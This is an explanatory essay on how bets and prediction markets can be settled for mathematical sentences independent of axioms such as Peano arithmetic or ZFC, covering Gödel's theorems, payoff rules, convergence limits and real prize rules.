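# Betting on sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted

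## What is an independent sentence, and why is it hard to bet on?

A sentence is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some sentences independent, provided that a machine can check whether a given sentence is an axiom. Logicians have since found many examples, some about whole numbers and some about infinite sets.

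Philosophers and economists often measure how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which that person would bet on it, but this method is hard to apply to independent sentences. A bet needs an event that settles it, and for a mathematical sentence the obvious event is a proof or a refutation. If the sentence is independent of the axioms the bettors have agreed on, neither will ever be found using those axioms.

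### How an ordinary bet works

A *share* in a sentence is a contract that is meant to be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose Ann is willing to either buy or sell shares in "it will rain in Oslo tomorrow" at 30 cents. At a much higher price she would only want to sell, and at a much lower one only to buy, so it is reasonable to take 30% as her degree of belief. The next evening somebody reads the rain gauge, and the seller owes the buyer $1 if it rained. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same contract for mathematics. It treats the probabilities someone assigns while still working out what the axioms imply as prices in a market for such shares.

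The usual argument that Ann's prices should obey the laws of probability is that otherwise someone can make a *Dutch book* against her, meaning a set of bets, each acceptable at her own prices, that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she prices a sentence A and its negation, not-A, at 40 cents each. Bob buys one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so exactly one share pays, and Bob collects $1. He gains 20 cents at Ann's expense without needing to know anything about A. If she had priced both at 60 cents, Bob would have sold her one share of each for $1.20 and paid back $1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

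In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Vineberg (2016) traces this reasoning to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it and whether any version of the argument is cogent.

Bob profits only if someone pays him the dollar. Suppose each share pays only when someone proves its sentence from these axioms, and A is independent of them. Then neither share ever pays, and Bob has given Ann 80 cents for two worthless shares. Her prices are still incoherent, but Bob can no longer profit from them.

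### Theories and what they leave open

In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of formulas that a machine can check line by line. A theory *refutes* a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *complete* if it always proves one or the other. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a bookmaker who used one to settle bets would owe a dollar on every share.

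Two theories matter most here. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the property always passes from one number to the next, then every number has it. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

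Alfred Tarski proved that the standard first-order theory of Euclidean geometry is complete and that an algorithm can decide every question in it, so a bookmaker who took bets only in that language could settle them all. Arithmetic with addition alone is also complete. But by Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem*, as later improved by J. Barkley Rosser, any consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication of whole numbers leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. By the *second incompleteness theorem*, such a theory, with slightly more arithmetic in it, cannot prove its own consistency.

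The proof works by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that" becomes a relation between numbers, which the theory, call it F, can express and verify case by case. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence

G ↔ "no number codes a proof of G in F".

Suppose F proved G. F could then prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving not-G, so F would be inconsistent. Now suppose F proved not-G. Then F would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Gödel had to assume that F does not do this, and Rosser found a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough. The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside F. F proves "if F is consistent, then G",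 so a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

Adding G as an axiom still leaves the theory incomplete, because the enlarged theory has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true of every further extension that an algorithm can describe. The theory does have a *completion*, meaning a consistent extension that decides every sentence. To construct one, we go through all the sentences one at a time, adding each sentence if it is consistent with the theory so far and adding its negation otherwise. But no algorithm can carry out this procedure, because no algorithm can tell in general whether adding a sentence would lead to a contradiction.

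PA has a great many completions, and any two of them differ on some sentence. One has a special status. It consists of all the sentences true in the *standard model*, which is logicians' name for the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Most people take every sentence of arithmetic to be simply true or false in that model. Other completions describe non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers and extra "infinite" ones beyond them. In a model where the sentence Con(PA), short for "PA is consistent", fails, some object satisfies the formula "codes a proof of 0 = 1". That object is one of the extra numbers, and nobody could ever write it down and check it.

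Independence is always relative to a theory. Any sentence can be proved in some theory, trivially in one that has it as an axiom, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the popular claim that Gödel found truths nobody can prove. A betting contract that pays on "a proof" without naming the theory would therefore pay on any sentence.

### Sorting sentences by what a search can show

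How hard a bet can be to settle depends on the form of the sentence. Logicians classify the sentences of arithmetic by how the quantifiers "some number" and "every number" alternate in front of a property that a machine can check for any given number in finite time.

| Class | Form | Example | What a single found case can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | Some number has this checkable property | "This program halts" (at some step) | That the sentence is true |
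| Π1 | Every number has this checkable property | Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | That the sentence is false |
| Π2 | For every x there is a y with a checkable relation to x | The twin prime conjecture: beyond every x there is a pair of primes that differ by 2 | Neither |

If a Σ1 sentence is true, some number makes it true, and even a weak theory can verify that it does, so PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. PA also refutes every false Π1 sentence, because it can verify a counterexample. Goldbach's conjecture is Π1, so a proof that it is independent of PA would show that it is true. Gödel's G is also Π1, which is why people describe it as "true but unprovable" (unprovable in F, that is).

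Learning that a Π2 sentence is independent of PA, however, doesn't by itself reveal whether it is true. Nor does checking individual cases. For the twin prime conjecture, finding a twin pair beyond a million doesn't settle whether there is another beyond a billion, and a long stretch with no twins might end further on.

### Four situations behind one word

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses. A sentence is undecidable in a theory if it is independent of that theory, and a theory is undecidable if no algorithm can determine which sentences are its theorems. Informally, people also use the word for questions that nobody has answered yet. Bettors need to distinguish at least four situations.

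Sometimes the only obstacle is a long computation. PA proves or refutes the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is a 9", and any schoolbook method for computing π would eventually give the answer, though not in anybody's lifetime. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner with no shortcut should put the probability at about 10%. That probability isn't strictly coherent. If the sentence is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every provable sentence does, and a consequence must be at least as probable as what it follows from. A perfectly coherent bettor would therefore price the share at exactly $1 or exactly $0. In principle, somebody with an enormously powerful computer could exploit a price of 10 cents.

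An open conjecture is different, because nobody knows whether a proof or refutation of it exists. The twin prime conjecture is still open. In September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, lowered the best known bound on the gap between infinitely many pairs of primes from 246 to 186. But in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Su said that a proof of the conjecture is still very far off and that the present method hits a structural barrier before it reaches a gap of 2.

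People still give betting odds on such statements. In the discussion under *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put about 98% on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson initially put 99.99999% on e + π being irrational, then came down to 99.99% when a mathematician pushed back. The argument for such confidence was that at most one of e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational, since subtracting two rational ones would make π rational, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the first.

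Whether a problem is open also depends on the date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that AI systems and people working with them solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. One participant in Aaronson's discussion had guessed that the Riemann hypothesis had a real chance of being independent of ZFC and of every stronger axiom then under consideration, and anyone who had refused to bet on it for that reason would have missed a payout.

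Other sentences are true in the standard model but cannot be proved in a particular theory. Con(PA) is the clearest example. PA cannot prove it, by the second incompleteness theorem, and cannot refute it either, because PA proves no false Σ1 sentences and "PA is inconsistent" is one. ZFC does prove Con(PA). In ZFC, one can construct the set of natural numbers and verify that PA's axioms hold there. Since 0 = 1 doesn't hold there, PA cannot prove it, so PA is consistent.

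Goodstein's theorem is a less self-referential case. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well, so that 4 is 2². To get the next term, we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. We then rewrite the result in base 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormously long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. His proof pairs it with a strictly decreasing sequence of infinite ordinals, which must end. ZFC can carry out that proof, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the theorem.

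The theorem has the Π2 form "for every start there is a step at which the sequence hits 0". For each particular start, "this one hits 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA therefore proves every single case, including the case for 4, where the number of steps has more than 120 million digits, but it does not prove the general statement. Under a contract that accepts only proofs from PA, a share in any single case would eventually pay, but a share in the theorem would never settle.

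The continuum hypothesis (CH) is even harder to bet on. Georg Cantor conjectured that every infinite set of real numbers is either the same size as the set of whole numbers or the same size as the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent. CH is not a sentence of arithmetic, so the standard model of the natural numbers does not determine whether it is true. Adding CH or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about whole numbers, so no computation's result could depend on whether CH is true. Gödel thought that CH has a definite truth value that better axioms would reveal. Others think there is no fact of the matter, in which case "pays $1 if true" may not describe any event.

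### Whether anyone knows a procedure

Alex Mennen, who has written on the limits of logical induction, sorts these cases by whether anyone knows a procedure that would settle the question. If a procedure is known but nobody has had the computing power to run it, as with the far digits of π, Mennen calls the uncertainty *logical*. A proof or a refutation certainly exists, but we don't know which. If no such procedure is known, Mennen calls the uncertainty *mathematical*, because it concerns what is true and not merely what a known calculation would return. The twin prime conjecture is one example. Another is the Collatz conjecture, which says that halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 eventually brings every starting number to 1. ProofAtlas, a site for machine-checked mathematics, still lists it as open. (Many writers, including Garrabrant and colleagues, use "logical uncertainty"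 for both kinds.) A Σ1 sentence such as "this program halts" falls between the two categories, because it has a proof if it is true but may have no refutation if it is false.

Mennen points out that if one applies ordinary probability theory to mathematics by spreading one's belief over the different completions of a theory, one cannot learn from checking provable cases. Mathematicians gain confidence in Goldbach's conjecture partly by checking even numbers one after another. But each checked case is provable, so every completion already contains it and its coherent price is $1 from the start. Checking it therefore could not change the price of the conjecture.

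Instead of pricing every sentence, Mennen suggests opening a market in a sentence only once there is a proof that it will be settled. This may lose little in practice, since many practical questions are like decrypting an intercepted message, which some slow algorithm can always do. The drawback is that general sentences are often the fastest way to settle particular ones. Someone who trusts that n objects always have n! orderings can calculate 100! instead of counting the orderings of 100 objects one by one. Without a price for the general claim, the market has no direct measure of how far to trust this shortcut.

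### What a payoff rule has to fix

Keeping the market open for independent sentences requires a *payoff rule*, which specifies who pays whom, when, and on what evidence.

Who pays, and when, matters if the sentence is never proved or refuted. If buyers pay for their shares up front, the seller keeps the money, but if both sides deposit their stakes with a third party, everybody's money stays locked up.

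A betting contract has to specify when it pays, even for a sentence that does get settled. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, along with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a mathematician at MIT had compiled the code shortly before noon and a second researcher did so a few hours later, while slower checks for tampered definitions were still running. A share in the hypothesis could reasonably have paid at any of those moments. For a sentence that might be independent, the contract also has to specify whether it expires and, if so, what happens to the stakes.

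*On what evidence* is the hardest of the three to write down, because somebody has to confirm that the proof proves the sentence in the contract. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, using a subtraction that stops at zero, so that the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checking programs correctly accepted the proof, but the sentence it proved wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

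The contract must also name the theories whose proofs count, and it is not enough to require that they be consistent. Aaronson gives the example of ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". This theory is consistent if ZFC is, but it proves that a certain program halts when the program actually runs forever. A bookmaker who accepted proofs from any consistent theory would eventually owe a dollar on a sentence and another on its negation. If the contract fixes a list of theories, the payout can depend on which ones are listed. A share in Goodstein's theorem pays at once if the list includes ZFC, and never if PA is the strongest theory on it. For CH, the two sides would first have to agree on an axiom beyond ZFC, but any axiom strong enough to settle CH would decide the bet for one of them.

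## What happens if a bet is settled only by proof, refutation or checking cases?

Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed on a theory. The simplest contract they can write pays the holder of a share $1 on the day somebody proves the sentence in that theory, and otherwise pays nothing. This is close to how people usually bet on open problems. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that the traders end up predicting whether someone will prove the sentence rather than whether it is true.

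### Paying only on a proof

Suppose the theory is PA, and Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that it proves a sentence A, a 20% chance that it refutes A, and a 30% chance that it does neither. If we ignore how long a proof might take, a share in A is worth 50 cents to her and a share in not-A is worth 20 cents, for a total of 70 cents. If she became certain that A was independent of PA, both shares would be worth nothing to her.

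With an ordinary bet, Bob could exploit prices like these by buying both shares. Here he would pay 70 cents for a 70% chance of $1, which is a fair gamble. Ann's prices are therefore coherent, but only as prices for the events "PA proves A" and "PA refutes A". If PA is consistent, these events can't both happen, but it's possible that neither will. Ann gives that a probability of 30%, which accounts for the missing 30 cents.

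Her prices don't show how likely she thinks A is to be true. If PA proves only truths, A is true in the 50% of cases where PA proves it and false in the 20% where PA refutes it. The other 30% could be split between true and false in any proportion, so her probability that A is true could be anything from 50% to 80%. Trading in these shares would not narrow that range.

Compound sentences cause a further problem. For any sentence A, PA proves "A or not-A" in a few lines, so a share in that sentence pays $1 almost immediately. One share in A plus one share in not-A ought to be worth the same, but if A is independent, the pair never pays anything. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed also relies on proofs, but it counts a trader who holds both shares as owning a dollar, which lets independent sentences have prices above zero.

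Adding a deadline at least guarantees that every bet ends. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes such bets on a blockchain, a public ledger that grows block by block. Alice stakes 50 bars (the currency in the example) that Bob will have no proof of a sentence P when the ledger reaches a given block, and Bob stakes 10 bars that he will. These stakes imply a probability of 10 in 60, or about 17%, that Bob will have a proof. If Charlie then offers 50 bars against Alice's 50 that *he* will have a proof by that block, the implied probability is 50%. The probabilities can differ even though both bets concern P, because each bet depends on what a particular person will find.

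Someone who secretly has a proof, like Daria in the same example, should bet as much as possible against Alice. Someone who secretly has a refutation can safely bet any amount that no proof will appear, unless the theory turns out to be inconsistent. If P is independent, Alice collects at the deadline, whether or not P is true.

### Nobody can announce every dead bet

Without a deadline, the bookmaker might hope to close the account on A by announcing that the theory will never decide it. That announcement would have to rest on the statement

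"no number codes a proof of A, and no number codes a proof of not-A".

The claim that a theory neither proves nor refutes A is a Π1 sentence, since a machine can check whether any given number codes a proof or refutation of A. But a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can never prove this about one of its own sentences. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a theory that leaves at least one sentence unproved must be consistent, and the theory can prove this itself. If it also proved that it leaves A open, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

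A stronger theory can often prove that a sentence is independent of a weaker one. ZFC, for example, proves that Con(PA) is independent of PA. The extra strength the bookmaker needs can differ between the two sides of a bet. The theory PA + Con(PA), which adds Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, proves that PA does not prove Con(PA), because PA can carry out Gödel's argument for the second theorem. But proving that PA doesn't *refute* Con(PA) amounts to proving that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which PA + Con(PA) cannot do if it is consistent. A bookmaker who relied on this theory could write off the share in Con(PA), but would have to keep the share in its negation open indefinitely.

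Bettors can get around part of the problem by accepting a conditional proof. Gödel's and Cohen's results together show that if ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis (CH), and ZFC itself proves this conditional. If both sides assume that ZFC is consistent, they can agree that a pay-on-proof bet on CH can never be settled. Whether to return the stakes is a separate choice that affects the price of the bet.

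However, no mechanical method can identify every dead bet without also wrongly declaring some bets dead. Suppose a program eventually printed every sentence independent of PA and no others. Given any sentence, we could run this program while searching through all the proofs in PA, and we would eventually find a proof, find a refutation, or see the sentence printed. This would give us an algorithm for determining which sentences PA proves, and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Moving to a stronger theory may let us close more dead bets, but some will always stay open.

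### Paying on a witness, reclaiming on a counterexample

For sentences with only one quantifier, the bettors don't need a theory to settle the bet. A true Σ1 sentence has a *witness* (a number with the required property), so the contract can pay when somebody produces one. For example, a share in "this program halts" pays $1 when the program halts.

A counterexample can refute a false Π1 sentence, but no single case can establish a true one, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reverse the order of payment for these sentences. In their example, a share in "Bob will die" pays $1 if Bob dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" pays $1 immediately, and the holder must return it if he dies.

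Suppose Ann buys a share of this kind in Goldbach's conjecture for 90 cents. She receives $1 at once, so she is 10 cents ahead. If nobody ever finds a counterexample, she keeps the 10 cents. If somebody does, she returns the dollar and is 90 cents down. Someone who buys at 90 cents in an ordinary bet faces the same gains and losses, as does someone who *sells* a share in "Goldbach's conjecture is false" for 10 cents.

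This restores the reason for prices to add up to $1. If Ann prices the conjecture and its negation at 40 cents each, Bob buys both for 80 cents and immediately receives $1 on the conjecture. If a counterexample turns up, he returns that dollar and collects another on the negation. He is 20 cents ahead either way, even if nobody knows whether a counterexample exists.

The choice of rule can matter a lot for Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence because a machine can check whether any list of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1 from PA. Under the pay-and-reclaim rule, the holder gets $1 now and returns it if somebody presents such a proof. Anyone who is certain that PA is consistent should therefore value the share at $1, even though PA cannot prove Con(PA).

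Suppose a share in Con(PA) pays only if PA proves Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if it is consistent, but an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including Con(PA). The share would therefore pay only if Con(PA) is false.

| | Share in Con(PA) that pays on a proof from PA | Share in Con(PA) that pays now and can be reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | Never pays | Holder keeps $1 |
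| PA is inconsistent | Pays $1 once someone finds the proof | Holder returns $1 once someone finds the contradiction |

Under the pay-and-reclaim rule, a formal theory can help someone choose a bet, but it doesn't decide who wins. A trader who trusts ZFC will buy Con(PA) at 99 cents, because ZFC proves it, and will make a cent if that trust is justified. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want theories to play this role in markets generally. They object that if proofs from a fixed theory settle every bet, the market can't explain why anyone should believe that theory. They would like the answer to be "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market".

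The rule does have practical drawbacks. A holder who has spent the dollar may be unable to return it. The bettors can prevent this by leaving the dollar with a third party, but then the holder cannot spend it. Delay also affects prices. At 3% interest, a dollar that the holder must return in a hundred years costs only about 5 cents today, so a false Π1 sentence whose first counterexample takes a century to find is worth about 95 cents. A true Σ1 sentence whose witness takes a century to find is worth about 5 cents. The prices of a sentence and its negation still add up to $1, but events in the distant future have little effect on either price.

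### What news of independence is worth

Suppose someone proves in ZFC that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA. A pay-on-proof share that accepts only PA proofs becomes worthless. A pay-and-reclaim share rises to $1, because the conjecture must then be true. It is a Π1 sentence, and PA refutes every false Π1 sentence by verifying a counterexample. Similarly, every Σ1 sentence independent of PA is false, since PA proves all the true ones.

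The argument fails for Π2 sentences because their counterexamples are harder to verify. A counterexample to "for every x there is a y with this relation to x" is an x for which no y works. Confirming that no y works means ruling out infinitely many candidates. The claim that no y works is Π1, and PA may be unable to prove it even if it is true, so a false Π2 sentence may never be refuted.

A Π2 sentence that is independent of PA can be true or false. Goodstein's theorem is a true one. A false one is "for every x there is a y that codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". The condition on y doesn't mention x, so the sentence is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false and, like Con(PA), independent of PA. A trader who learns only that a Π2 sentence is independent of PA therefore can't tell whether to buy or sell.

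### Looking at a larger and larger window

One might try to handle sentences with two quantifiers by approximation. The negation of a Π2 sentence is a Σ2 sentence, which has the form "there is an x such that for every y, P(x, y)", where P is a machine-checkable relation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh picture such a sentence as a claim about an infinite checkerboard. The square in column x and row y is black if P(x, y) holds and white otherwise, so the Σ2 sentence means that some column is entirely black.

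Nobody can inspect an infinite column, but on day t the bookmaker can inspect the first t columns down to row t. Suppose the share is worth $1 that day if at least one of these columns is black down to row t, and nothing otherwise. One might expect the daily value to settle on the right answer as t grows.

It doesn't if P(x, y) means x ≥ y. This is the window on day 4:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
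|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | white | white | white | black |
| y = 3 | white | white | black | black |
| y = 2 | white | black | black | black |
| y = 1 | black | black | black | black |

Column 4 is entirely black. On day 5 it gets a white square in row 5, but column 5 enters the window at the same time and is entirely black. The same thing happens every day, so the share is worth $1 forever. Yet the sentence is false, because it means that some number is at least as large as every number.

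The flaw is that a different column can make the share worth $1 each day, so we could try requiring the same one. Each day the bookmaker finds the leftmost column that is still black throughout the window. The share is worth $1 if this is the same column as the day before, and nothing otherwise. This deals with x ≥ y, where the column changes every day. It also works whenever the sentence is true, because every column to the left of the first fully black one eventually shows a white square. From then on, the bookmaker picks the fully black column every day, and the share stays at $1.

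Suppose instead that each column x has a single white square, in row 10^x. No column is entirely black, so the sentence is false. The bookmaker's choice changes on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and stays the same in between. The share is worthless on those days and worth $1 on nearly all the others, so its value never settles. A trader could not use a long run of $1 values to tell this board from one with a fully black column.

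### Why no single rule works for every sentence

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that some classes of sentences have no computable rule for assigning daily values that approach $1 if a sentence is true and $0 if it is false. This holds for any class that includes all Σ4 or all Π4 sentences, which have four alternating quantifiers.

The first step of the proof is to count quantifiers. "The values approach $1" means that for every margin of error there is a day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of $1. The pattern "for every, there is, for every" makes this a Π3 statement. If the rule worked, one Π3 formula would therefore define truth for the whole class. The next step uses Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. A formula that did so would let us construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", by the same coding that Gödel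 used for G.

In this case the construction gives a sentence that is true exactly when the rule's values for it do not approach $1. The rule therefore fails either way, because its values do not approach $1 if the sentence is true, and they approach $1 instead of $0 if it is false. The sentence is the negation of a Π3 statement, so it is Σ3, and adding an idle quantifier turns it into a Σ4 or Π4 sentence. The lemma also covers scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for the probability p that they report. For the same reason, no computable score can approach log(p) whenever a sentence is true and log(1 − p) whenever it is false.

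Such rules already fail for Σ2 sentences. This follows from the limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959. By this lemma, a program can make daily guesses that eventually stop changing and end on the right answer exactly when the question has both a Σ2 form and a Π2 form.

To see how this applies to bets, suppose that the values are in whole cents and that a rule works for every Σ2 sentence. Its values always approach either $1 or $0, so we only need to know on which side of 50 cents they end up. A sentence is true if from some day on its value always exceeds 50 cents, which is a Σ2 condition. Equally, it is true if its value exceeds 50 cents on infinitely many days, which is a Π2 condition. Every Σ2 sentence would then be equivalent to a Π2 sentence that we could find mechanically. We can show directly that this is impossible by constructing a sentence E that is equivalent to

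"from some day on, the rule never values E above 50 cents".

E is a Σ2 sentence. If E is true, its value eventually stays at or below 50 cents, so it doesn't approach $1. If E is false, its value goes above 50 cents infinitely often, so it doesn't approach $0. The rule therefore fails on E. No rule works for all Π2 sentences either, because we could turn such a rule into one for Σ2 sentences by paying $1 minus whatever it pays on the negation.

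These results are about *uniform* rules, meaning single rules that have to work for every sentence in a class. For any one sentence with a truth value, a correct rule trivially exists. For the twin prime conjecture, that rule is "value it at $1 every day" if the conjecture is true and "value it at $0 every day" if it is false. But a bookmaker who has to write the contract before knowing the answer can't tell which of the two to use.

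Including proofs in the rule doesn't avoid the problem, but it limits which sentences the rule can get wrong. Suppose the bookmaker searches through the proofs of ZFC and permanently fixes a sentence's value as soon as ZFC proves or refutes it. If ZFC's theorems about whole numbers are true, the rule is right about every sentence of arithmetic that ZFC decides. The sentence E for this rule must therefore be independent of ZFC, however the bookmaker values the sentences ZFC leaves undecided.

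Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied this kind of decision by convergence in 1965. Putnam called the properties a machine can decide this way "trial and error predicates". The machine may change its answer any finite number of times, and its last answer is right, but in general nobody can tell when it has given its last answer. Putnam also showed that with a maximum number of changes fixed in advance, a machine can decide exactly the properties built from Σ1 properties with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a share in "program A halts and program B does not" is worth nothing until A halts, then $1, and then nothing again if B halts, so its value changes at most twice.

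For questions that are not trial and error predicates, a bookmaker has to give up either computability or convergence to the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give up convergence. They replace the fixed window with a game in which the two sides of the bet choose the columns and rows.

### How real prizes and markets deal with independence

In *Collatz Prizes offered by Ingo Althofer*, last updated on 5 November 2026, Ingo Althöfer offers a main prize of €1,000 for proving or disproving the Collatz conjecture by the end of 2037. He also explicitly allows for independence, stating that if the problem is undecidable, "a proof of undecidability qualifies also for the prize."

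The clause needs to name a theory but doesn't. "Undecidable" must mean independent of some set of axioms here. The other meaning, that no algorithm gives the right answer, can't apply because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" does. Independence may be much easier to prove for a very weak set of axioms than for PA or ZFC. The Collatz conjecture also has the Π2 form "for every start there is a step at which the sequence reaches 1". Althöfer might therefore have to pay for a proof of independence that left everyone as unsure as before whether the conjecture is true.

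Some prediction markets do name the theory. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the rules of *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050* accept a proof in either direction or an "exotic outcome" such as independence from ZFC. This suits a bet on whether the problem gets resolved, but not a bet on the answer. In the discussion under *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, Aaronson argues that a fast program for the relevant logic problem either exists or doesn't, and that which axioms can prove it is a secondary question. P ≠ NP is another Π2 sentence, since it means that for every program and every polynomial time limit there is an input on which the program fails. Its independence from ZFC would not reveal whether it is true.

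The wording can also be inconsistent about whether undecidability counts. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems. A result about undecidability counts, but the system must also have "its proof or disproof" published in a peer-reviewed journal. Taken literally, a proof that a conjecture is independent is neither a proof nor a disproof of it.

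Another Manifold market, *Does P = NP?*, closes in the year 3000 and resolves once there is a widely accepted proof either way. Its price was 6%. A proof of independence would not meet that condition, so the market might never pay. The two sides' prices still add up to 100%, because the site displays a single probability and treats the rest as the price of "no". This hides the possibility that neither side gets paid. Suppose Ann has the same beliefs as before (50% provable, 20% refutable, 30% neither) and treats money locked up forever as lost. "Yes" is then worth 50 cents to her and "no" is worth 20 cents, so she will buy "yes" below 50% and "no" above 80%. At any price in between she has no reason to trade, so displayed prices of 60% and 75% would be equally compatible with her beliefs.

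*Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?*, also on Manifold, offered four outcomes in an attempt to separate truth from provability: provably true, provably false, unprovably true and unprovably false. The market's creator suspected that some of these were impossible but wasn't sure which. "Unprovably false" is impossible because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so if it were false, ZFC would refute it. "Unprovably true" was a possible outcome, but establishing it would have required axioms beyond ZFC.

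One trader in that market asked what would happen if somebody proved the hypothesis outside ZFC, or if ZFC turned out to be inconsistent. The first case matters for the proof of November 2026, which uses the proof checker Lean. Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a proof in Lean does not automatically establish that the hypothesis is "provably true in ZFC". Someone would still have to check that the proof doesn't use the extra strength.

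The largest prizes, $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, have no rule for independence proofs. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution in either direction can win for P versus NP and for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. For the other problems, a counterexample can win if it effectively resolves the problem, or earn a smaller award if the problem survives with a special case removed. The institute would have to decide at its own discretion whether an independence proof satisfactorily answered the official question.

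The Clay Mathematics Institute pays a Millennium Prize only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept the proof. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved and formally verified, the institute wrote in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* that the principles behind these rules remain valid and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

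*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the problems, has a much more mechanical rule. A solution is a complete Lean proof of one of the listed propositions, using only three named axioms beyond Lean's built-in logic. This rule fixes the theory and leaves little to judgement once people agree that the formal statement correctly states the problem. It also excludes a proof that a problem is independent, unless someone adds that claim to the list as a separate proposition.

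A bookmaker who paid whenever Lean accepted a proof could have paid out on an invalid one in July 2026. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a complete "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July, made with the help of AI. It was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks each step. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

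While the bug existed, someone who knew about it could have made the kernel accept a proof of anything, and so collected on any share. According to Lean's release note (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But requiring both programs to agree would not have been a complete safeguard. Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate one in nanoda.

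## Can a bet pay if the sentence has no truth value?

Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem are true even though PA can't prove them, so someone who bets on either is right, whether or not the bet ever pays. But the continuum hypothesis (CH) may have no truth value, which would leave the value of a share in it undefined. The two sides can define that value by adding one of several clauses to the bet, and a bettor with fixed beliefs should offer a different price under each.

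### One universe of sets or many

On the traditional view, there is one universe of sets and CH is either true or false in it, but ZFC describes that universe too incompletely to settle which. One argument for this view starts from the fact that ZFC's axioms cover only the properties of sets that a formula can express. If we read the axioms as covering every property instead, a theorem Ernst Zermelo published in 1930 implies that all structures satisfying them agree about CH. Critics reply that "every property" already assumes a definite range of arbitrary sets, which is the point in dispute.

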